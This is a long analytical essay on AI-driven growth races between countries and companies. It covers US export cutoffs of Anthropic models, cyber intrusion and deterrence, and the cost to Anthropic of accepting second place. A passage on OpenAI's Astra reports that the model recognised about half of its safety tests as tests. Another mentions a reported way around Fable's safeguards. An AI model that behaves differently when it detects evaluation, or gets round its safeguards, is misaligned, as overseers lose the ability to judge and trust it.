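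If an economy's growth rate rises in proportion to its output, a larger economy pulls further ahead of a smaller one. Suppose one country has an output of 2 and initially grows by 4 per cent a year, while another has an output of 1 and initially grows by 2 per cent. After about 12 and a half years, the larger economy has doubled to 4 and is growing by 8 per cent a year, while the smaller has reached only 1.33. About six years later, their outputs are 8 and 1.6, so the larger economy is five times the size of the smaller. If both had grown at the same constant rate, it would still be only twice the size.

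Trade weakens this argument. Countries that trade freely grow more as a single economy would, so a leader with 25 per cent of world output that tried to grow on its own could fall behind a bloc of all the others. Davidson concludes that a leader needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the others. He thinks the United States might reach that share. Britain's share rose about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he calculates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies already have more than half, so an alliance might outgrow its rivals sooner than any single country could outgrow the rest of the world.

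The leader would also need things it can't make. The Dutch company ASML, for example, builds the machines that print the most advanced chips. Davidson expects a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level for a while. A leader might accept that loss if its economy could later double every year. It might also reduce its trade gradually, or threaten to leave to get better terms.

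Energy and raw materials are harder to negotiate over. A country whose output grows by 30 per cent a year for 14 years ends up producing 39 times as much. If it started with a sixth of the world's energy use and its needs rose in proportion, it would need more than six times the world's current energy use. More efficient machines would reduce that figure, but in Coefficient Giving's *Catchup growth technical note*, the size of any take-off depends on whether land, energy or materials run short. Davidson suggests that a leader might eventually look to space for energy, since only about a billionth of the sun's output reaches the Earth. A leader that claimed most of the rest while it was ahead could make a temporary lead permanent.

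Davidson is least sure about imitation. In the 14-year example, the other countries never learn to grow faster. Suppose instead that they copy the leader and also start to grow by 30 per cent a year, but later. If they are seven months behind, the leader's share rises from 25 to about 28 per cent and stays there. If they are five years behind, it reaches about 52 per cent. A short delay therefore does little harm if growth is steady, but it does more if growth keeps accelerating. Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation, compares countries that adopt AI late to cyclists who reach a downhill stretch after the leader, because the same gap in seconds becomes a longer gap in metres. In its central scenario, late adoption leaves average incomes in the developing world at about a fifth of what they would have been with no delay.

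To stop imitation, the leader's government would have to prevent its companies from selling abroad. Davidson thinks this would be difficult in the United States, where several AI companies compete for customers. Most of the world's factories and workers are in other countries, so an American company could earn a great deal by using its AI to help German engineers build robots in existing factories. The robots would then be in Germany, where other companies could study them and the government could tax them.

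Daniel Kokotajlo disputed this in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a discussion of the piece on LessWrong. He argued that people take months to take apart a foreign product and work out how to make it, however fast its designers work, so if the leader's AI were advancing at 100 times the normal speed, the copy would be obsolete before anyone finished it. Davidson replied that the imitators would have AI as well, though he accepted that AI six months behind might be too slow. He added that a company such as ASML could refuse a bad offer from the leader and wait six months to do business with the second-placed developer. Kokotajlo thought the leader could hack ASML, buy it or hire away its staff.

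They also disagreed about how much the German factories would help Germany. Kokotajlo compared them to the mines and railways that Europeans built in their colonies, which did not make the colonies independent. A runner-up whose factories all belong to the leader's companies could likewise have a growing economy but little control over it.

Nuclear deterrence offers little protection against being outgrown. Davidson leaves military intervention out of his analysis, but a runner-up could hardly make a credible threat of nuclear war over another month of 2 per cent growth in its rival's economy. The runner-up's weapons would still protect it from invasion, though they might not do so forever against a leader that had become so much richer. With 38 times its rival's income, the leader could spend ten times as much on interceptors as the rival spent on missiles, and this would still be a much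 smaller share of its income.

### When the leader is also the supplier

A lead in AI can give a government power over foreigners long before it changes anyone's share of world output. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order included the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to switch off both models for every customer to be sure of complying. As Anthropic understood it, officials believed that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The company replied that the method had revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

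The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Before then, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had lost access to Anthropic's Mythos, while some companies that had tested it early, including Cisco and Dragos, kept theirs (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*). The department can withdraw access again whenever it chooses, according to *Trump puts allies on notice* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a reprint of an Axios article.

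Washington's order showed how quickly a government can cut off foreign users, even those in allied countries. It did those countries little visible damage, because Anthropic's other models stayed available and the order lasted less than three weeks. It was also not coercion, since Washington did not demand anything from the countries it cut off.

The episode also showed a limit on the threat, because the United States hurt its own companies and citizens as well. Future cutoffs may do less harm at home. In a note to clients, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality. With such controls, the government could cut off one country and leave everyone else connected. By Sechser and Fuhrmann's reasoning, a threat is more likely to work when carrying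 it out does so little harm to the country making it.

Governments can withdraw other parts of the technology too. In January 2025, the Biden administration announced a rule that would have let 18 close partners buy advanced AI chips freely but capped sales to most other countries, including Poland, a NATO member that hosts American troops. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, before companies had to comply with it. In April it had stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China without a licence, but it reversed that decision in the summer. In July 2025, Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU sanctioned it. Nayara's staff lost their email and other tools for several days, although neither India nor the United States had imposed those sanctions.

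A buyer has more time to adapt to some of these measures than to others. Chips that a country already owns keep working for years after the seller stops supplying new ones, so a ban mainly slows its next purchases. A company that rents computing power can lose it within a day, along with any data it hasn't copied elsewhere. Access to a model can end within hours. A government that fears pressure from the leader therefore has good reason to own chips at home, even if renting them abroad is cheaper.

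Repeated threats also encourage buyers to find other suppliers. When the United States allowed H20 sales again, Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chips, partly because it didn't want to depend on a supplier that might cut them off again. China, the main runner-up, is less exposed to this kind of pressure than America's friends are, because years of American restrictions have forced it to develop its own models and chips. Each further restriction also leaves Washington with less that it can threaten to withhold.

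### States with neither frontier models nor nuclear weapons

Countries that rely on others for both AI and nuclear protection are in the weakest position. When Anthropic first limited access to Mythos in April 2026, European governments had to prepare for a new kind of hacking tool they could not examine. Politico asked officials from eight European national cybersecurity agencies, and only Germany's had begun talks with the company, but it had not been able to test the model, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*.

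The EU does have another kind of influence, because companies must follow its rules to sell to its 450 million people. Sevenard and Cook (2026) argue in *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty* that regulating a technology is not the same as controlling it. They cite a 7 July action plan in which the European Commission acknowledged that companies develop frontier AI mostly outside the EU and that opaque processes often determine who may use it.

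Both kinds of influence may soon play a part in negotiations. The Trump administration dislikes Europe's AI rules, and the EU wants access to Mythos. In July, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the EU hoped to intensify its talks with Anthropic about access, but that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation", according to Ya Libnan. If European governments later weakened those rules to get the models, they would have given up some independence without any threat of attack.

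A state allied with the leader normally gets better access. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos in April, when most European agencies knew little about it. In June the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supplies of chips and critical minerals. The United Arab Emirates wants trusted partners to help decide how to control advanced AI, rather than have the rules imposed on them. But the June order cut off all foreigners, including Canadians, whose country is one of America's closest intelligence partners. *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models* (Rieger, 2026), published in Canada's BetaKit, reported that the decision had sent "shockwaves through tech".

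Relying on one ally for both defence and AI makes it harder to refuse that ally's requests. Japan and Germany depend on the United States for nuclear protection as well as frontier models, so in a dispute about AI they also have to consider their defence. Allies' own industries give them some bargaining power. The leader needs Dutch chipmaking machines, Taiwanese chip factories and Japanese chemicals, which would take years to replace. Many poorer countries have nothing comparable to withhold.

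Open-weight models give a country more independence in one respect, because nobody else can switch off a model that it has downloaded and runs on its own computers. A government could keep such a model as a backup in case it lost access to a better one. The backup would probably be good enough for a hospital or a tax office, but less so for cyber defence.

A country that uses an open model still depends partly on others, because it needs chips to run the model and the developer can decide not to release the next version. Since the leading open models are Chinese, a country that adopts them to escape American pressure may also import the views that Beijing wants those models to express. Most governments will probably use a mixture of approaches. According to Ya Libnan, A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian AI company Cohere expects them to join Pax Silica and work with American suppliers where they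 can. "We'll build around what we can't," Bhadelia said.

None of these countries can choose to lead, so their practical concern is how many suppliers they have. A state that can move its hospitals and ministries from an American model to a Chinese or European one within a month is hard to bully. If one leader pulled so far ahead that the alternatives were no longer useful, the state would have to accept the leader's terms or do without.

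### Intrusion short of war

A leader with better hackers could also work inside a rival country to reduce its independence. It could read the government's messages, plant software in the power grid for later use, or spread material designed to turn citizens against each other. According to the introduction to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon considers mass subversion of this last kind a greater threat from AGI than war between the great powers. This is partly because small groups and individuals would gain the same tools, so a runner-up could suffer even if the leader left it alone.

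Reading a rival's messages can be as useful as a military advantage. In Fearon's example of two equal rivals dividing $100, each will accept anything above $30, and a fair negotiation might end near $50. If one learns the other's limit, it can offer $31 and refuse to go higher. American codebreakers gave their negotiators this kind of advantage over Japan in 1921. An AI system that broke into a foreign ministry and summarised every document could provide the same advantage in every negotiation at once, and the victim might never find out why it kept getting bad terms.

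Deterrence works badly against such attacks because the victim may not know who was responsible, or even that an attack has happened. Karl Mueller makes this point in the same volume about covert attacks on AI programmes, including hacking, sabotage and assassination. In 2020 Russian intelligence used a corrupted update from the software company SolarWinds to enter the networks of several US government departments, and went undetected for months until a private security company noticed. The United States responded by imposing sanctions and expelling ten diplomats. If the world's strongest state could do no more than that to a weaker one, a runner-up should not expect to deter a leader.

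Suppose an intrusion is worth 10 units to the leader, and the victim has a 30 per cent chance of identifying the culprit and would then retaliate half of the time. The leader faces a 15 per cent chance of punishment, so the punishment would have to do about 67 units of harm to deter it. A runner-up could do that much harm only through something far more serious than the original offence, such as blacking out a city, and the leader could respond to that.

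The victim also has trouble telling spying from preparation for war, because a hacker who enters an electricity company's network to study it can use the same access to shut it down. In February 2024 American agencies said that Chinese hackers had been inside some US infrastructure networks for at least five years and appeared to be preparing for sabotage in a future crisis. Governments usually tolerate espionage because they all practise it, and treating every intrusion as preparation for an attack would cause frequent crises. But if they assume that every intrusion is only spying, they may leave an enemy in place until it is ready to act.

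The Chinese case also shows that a state can break into the networks of a rival that has better AI. A runner-up could keep some access to the leader's networks and threaten to use it if the leader did the same. The threat would weaken if the leader's AI became better at finding hidden intruders, and the runner-up might not learn that it had lost its access until it tried to use it.

Making intrusions less rewarding is more reliable than threatening to punish them. If the runner-up kept its most sensitive plans off its networks and could run its power grid by hand, the value of an intrusion to the attacker might fall from 10 to 4. A punishment of about 27 would then be enough to deter it, even if the runner-up was no better at identifying the attacker. Subversion is harder to defend against in this way, because the government of a free country can't cut voters off from the internet as it can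 a power station.

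## What second place means for an AI company

Most of what a state fears from a stronger rival would be a crime if one company did it to another. But while the law protects a company's property, it doesn't stop the company from losing sales to a competitor. A company that can't pay its bills has to close or find a buyer, and its models and chips may then go to someone less careful.

Companies in the same country can also solve the commitment problem in a way that states can't. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic can make the other keep a promise to slow down, but Congress could require both to do so, and courts would enforce the law. Without such a law, companies have less freedom to cooperate than states do, because antitrust rules restrict agreements between competitors. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support,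 according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

A law that slowed every American developer equally would leave their ranking much the same. They would lose some sales, but according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, the money would not necessarily go to Chinese developers.

### Rivals that are also suppliers

Google, Amazon and Microsoft compete with Anthropic, but they also rent it computing power, own shares in it and sell its models to their cloud customers. These sales brought in 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023, according to *Anthropic relies on rival Google, Amazon, Microsoft for 48% of revenue* (Alba, Torrence and Day, 2026). The three companies can see Anthropic's prices and could steer customers towards their own models. But they would lose business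 if they ruined Anthropic, which has promised to spend more than $269 billion with them.

Anthropic has agreed to pay Elon Musk's SpaceXAI up to $120.5 billion for computing power under terms that run into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). The payments should reach about $3.1 billion a month, more than half of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the third quarter. A company whose own models sell poorly can therefore still earn a great deal from a competitor's success, though few states profit from a rival's lead this way.

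### Whether a company has to lead to have influence

Amodei's case for staying at the frontier rests on what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practices spread because recruits and customers begin to expect them. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He thinks a leading company can do more to raise the others' standards, but he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

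The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in December that Anthropic's racing draws other companies into racing for both superintelligence and better practices. He considers even the best current practices badly inadequate, so he doesn't think the improvement justifies the race to superintelligence, especially since Amodei accepts that a company can raise standards from second place. He also wonders how reliable the recruits' messages are, because people who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise the things it is known for. Its competitors may then overestimate how much other recruits care about those things.

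The dispute depends on how much more a leader can achieve than a close runner-up. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is 20 per cent, and a company could reduce it to 17 per cent by setting an example from second place or to 15 per cent by setting one from first. Leading then reduces the risk by only two percentage points more than coming second. If the company's push for first place makes everyone hurry and adds more than two points of risk, it would do better to stay second.

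In September, Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators. OpenAI soon made the same promise, and the White House accord later that month recommended similar steps to the whole industry. Anthropic managed this in a quarter when, by Mowshowitz's account, its models had slipped in practical quality compared with OpenAI's, which supports his view that a company need not be clearly first. But Anthropic was still one of the two or three strongest developers, and a company a year behind might attract much less attention.

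Competitors can also adopt a practice in name more than in substance. Mowshowitz reports that the laboratories have let evaluators in but given them less access than employees have, partly to protect trade secrets.

It is also unclear how much of the race Anthropic caused. The forum post *was anthropic that strategically incompetent* calls the race to the top a failure, but points out that xAI started in March 2023, before Anthropic had released its first Claude model. At least one major competitor therefore entered the race without being prompted by Anthropic's products.

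### What restraint has cost so far

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Smaller experiments continued during the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the decision. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) adds that dozens of engineers had already moved from capabilities work to safety and security, and that more than 100 others were following.

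Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) uses a model from his forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic could therefore lose a noticeable part of its lead over OpenAI and still do very little to postpone the danger, since research has not stopped at either company.

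Anthropic also began experimenting with a waiting period. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research meant to make later models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Lifland estimates that if this rule were in force the whole time AI was taking over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

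Amodei wants Congress to require all frontier developers to wait 60 to 90 days. By Lifland's estimates, this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five. A company would give up less of its position under the longer wait than under the shorter one, provided the law also delayed its competitors.

The third measure, a pause on general releases of new frontier models until Anthropic's filters against misuse improve, may be the most expensive. More than 80 per cent of the company's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. A six-month pause wouldn't necessarily cost it that share of its sales, because many customers who move to each new model would have kept paying for the old one. The loss would depend mainly on whether a competitor released something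 better during the pause.

*Same Song, New Ticker*, an article in the Tech Trenches newsletter, gives a more hostile account of these measures. It says that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can check when training begins, and that the company kept selling new models in the meantime, with releases on 22 September and 9 November. It adds that Anthropic told prospective investors about the delay in October, as a business risk, before presenting it to the public as responsible leadership. The article still accepts that Anthropic moved the date, because a false statement to investors would carry legal risk.

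Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning of the announcement. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise may have had little to do with Amodei's essay, but investors evidently did not treat a six-week delay as a disaster.

Anthropic probably lost more by its earlier decision to hold back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei wrote in October that the company had likely given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so. Its revenue grew by about 45 per cent in the third quarter, down from about 145 per cent in the second. Estimates of its value fell from $2 trillion in mid-August to roughly $1.5 trillion in late October.

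The wait does not explain all of this. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also mentions that users disliked several of Anthropic's models, that OpenAI's Astra was impressive and that demand may be seasonal. Technology shares were also falling generally. Growth of 45 per cent a quarter, if it continued, would still more than quadruple revenue in a year. A period behind the leader slowed Anthropic's growth without shrinking its business, though several years behind might have done more harm.

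OpenAI has also accepted delays. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks after finding that Astra was extremely good at hacking. Researchers then tested the model and told OpenAI they could not tell whether it was safe, partly because it recognised about half of the tests as tests. OpenAI released it anyway. Companies may find it easier to delay training than a release because competitors take customers when a release is late, but customers don't notice a late training run for months.

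### Promises about a rival that is ahead or less careful

In its 2018 charter, written when it was still a nonprofit laboratory, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

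The promise addressed the danger that two close competitors would both skimp on safety near the end of a race. But OpenAI kept the right to decide which projects shared its values and how close they were to AGI. It has never announced that a rival met the conditions, and in 2026 it competes with Anthropic for customers, staff and computing power. If OpenAI tried to keep the promise, a pact between the two strongest American developers might conflict with the antitrust rules that worry Amodei.

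More recent company policies deal with less careful competitors. In its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, OpenAI said it might relax its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, it would confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm.

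Google DeepMind took a similar position in the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. It wrote that some precautions do society much less good if only one company takes them, and that its own adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

In February 2026, Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* and dropped a commitment to stop training whenever it could not first put adequate safeguards in place. It said instead that it would delay development if it was leading the race and considered the risk of catastrophe significant. This promise does not require a company to delay while it is in second place.

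| Company | Version | What a competitor's behaviour changes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025 | It may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | February 2025 | It may not adopt some measures if other developers don't |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | Its promise to delay depends on being ahead |

There is a reasonable argument for such clauses. If anyone can already get dangerous help from one company's model, a second company prevents little harm by withholding the same help, and it may lose the customers who pay for its safety research. The argument is weaker for loss of control, because each poorly controlled system adds to the risk of an accident.

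The clauses also let the least careful company influence everyone else's standards. If one developer drops a safeguard and a second relaxes its own in response, a third can cite two competitors instead of one to justify doing the same. OpenAI's conditions are meant to prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

The November delay did not depend on what any competitor did, so Anthropic is evidently willing to go somewhat further than its policy requires. But as Mowshowitz reads its IPO filings, the company does not intend to slow down alone beyond limited steps, and expects to lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. Yet Amodei is asking Congress for a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. These positions are consistent if he thinks Anthropic would lose too much by leaving the race on its own and wants the law to stop the race.

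### Whether a company can live on second place

How easily a company can survive behind the leader depends partly on how quickly its customers can leave. Lasn (2026) argues in *Anthropic Has No Moat* that customers can replace one model with another in an afternoon, because their software, instructions and data stay on their own computers. Easy switching makes falling behind more dangerous, but it also lets a company win customers back. Yeni Şafak notes that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has stayed at the top of the market for long.

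Other figures suggest that customers switch suppliers less readily. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900 per cent in September, which means that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026) reports that, in a poll of 500 American executives, 47 per cent said their companies would stop functioning properly if their main AI supplier shut off its service the next day.

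Neither figure shows what would happen if Anthropic's models fell well behind. Customers increased their spending during a year when Claude was among the best models available. A sudden shutdown is also much harder to cope with than a planned move over several months. A technology executive told ITPro that when Anthropic had to switch off its top models in June, teams that had prepared for the loss of any supplier barely noticed.

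If most users don't need the fastest model, as Jason Furman believes, runner-up companies benefit as well as states. But a follower can win many users while the leader keeps most of the revenue. On the developer platform Vercel, open models processed more than half of all text in August, up from 13 per cent in April, though Anthropic still took nearly two-thirds of the money spent there.

The price of processing text with AI has also fallen, by 97 per cent since the end of 2024, according to data from the research firm Morningstar. OpenAI cut prices fivefold in July, and Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by a fifth in September. The Chinese company Moonshot sells its Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. A company with last year's quality has to match these prices, so it can survive in second place only if its models are cheap to run or somebody else subsidises it.

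Meta can fund its AI from advertising revenue for as long as its managers think it worthwhile, even if its models trail. Mowshowitz thinks Meta's Wonder model is almost certainly no match for Claude Opus 5.5.

Anthropic gets nearly all its revenue from AI. Since late 2025 it has agreed to pay at least $417 billion for chips and servers, which is almost 13 years of revenue at its pace in the first half of 2026. It owes most of this whether or not it uses the capacity. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that its customers have made no such commitment and can leave at any time.

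Committing money to computing power helps an AI company stay first but makes second place harder to survive. Suppose a company has sales of 100 a year, pays 60 for computing power it cannot cancel and spends 30 on everything else, leaving a profit of 10. If it slips to second place and loses a fifth of its sales, it will lose 5 a year even if it cuts its other spending to 25. A competitor with the same sales and other spending that had committed only 30 to computing power would make a profit of 25.

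Anthropic held almost $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, and its share sale in November raised another $81 billion. This money would cover losses for some time, but not all of its commitments if demand collapsed.

Investors might also object to restraint before a company ran short of money. According to Yeni Şafak, Anthropic warned investors in its IPO filing that its safety measures might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious competitors. In CBS News's *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu of the Wharton School said the company was asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while acknowledging that capability might outpace safety.

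Anthropic's shareholders have limited power to make it go faster. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company must by law balance their financial interests against a public purpose, the responsible development of AI. Its founders control 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the board. These arrangements give Anthropic's managers more freedom to accept second place than managers of an ordinary company have. But shareholders can still sell their shares, which would make it harder for Anthropic to raise money for the chips it needs to catch up.
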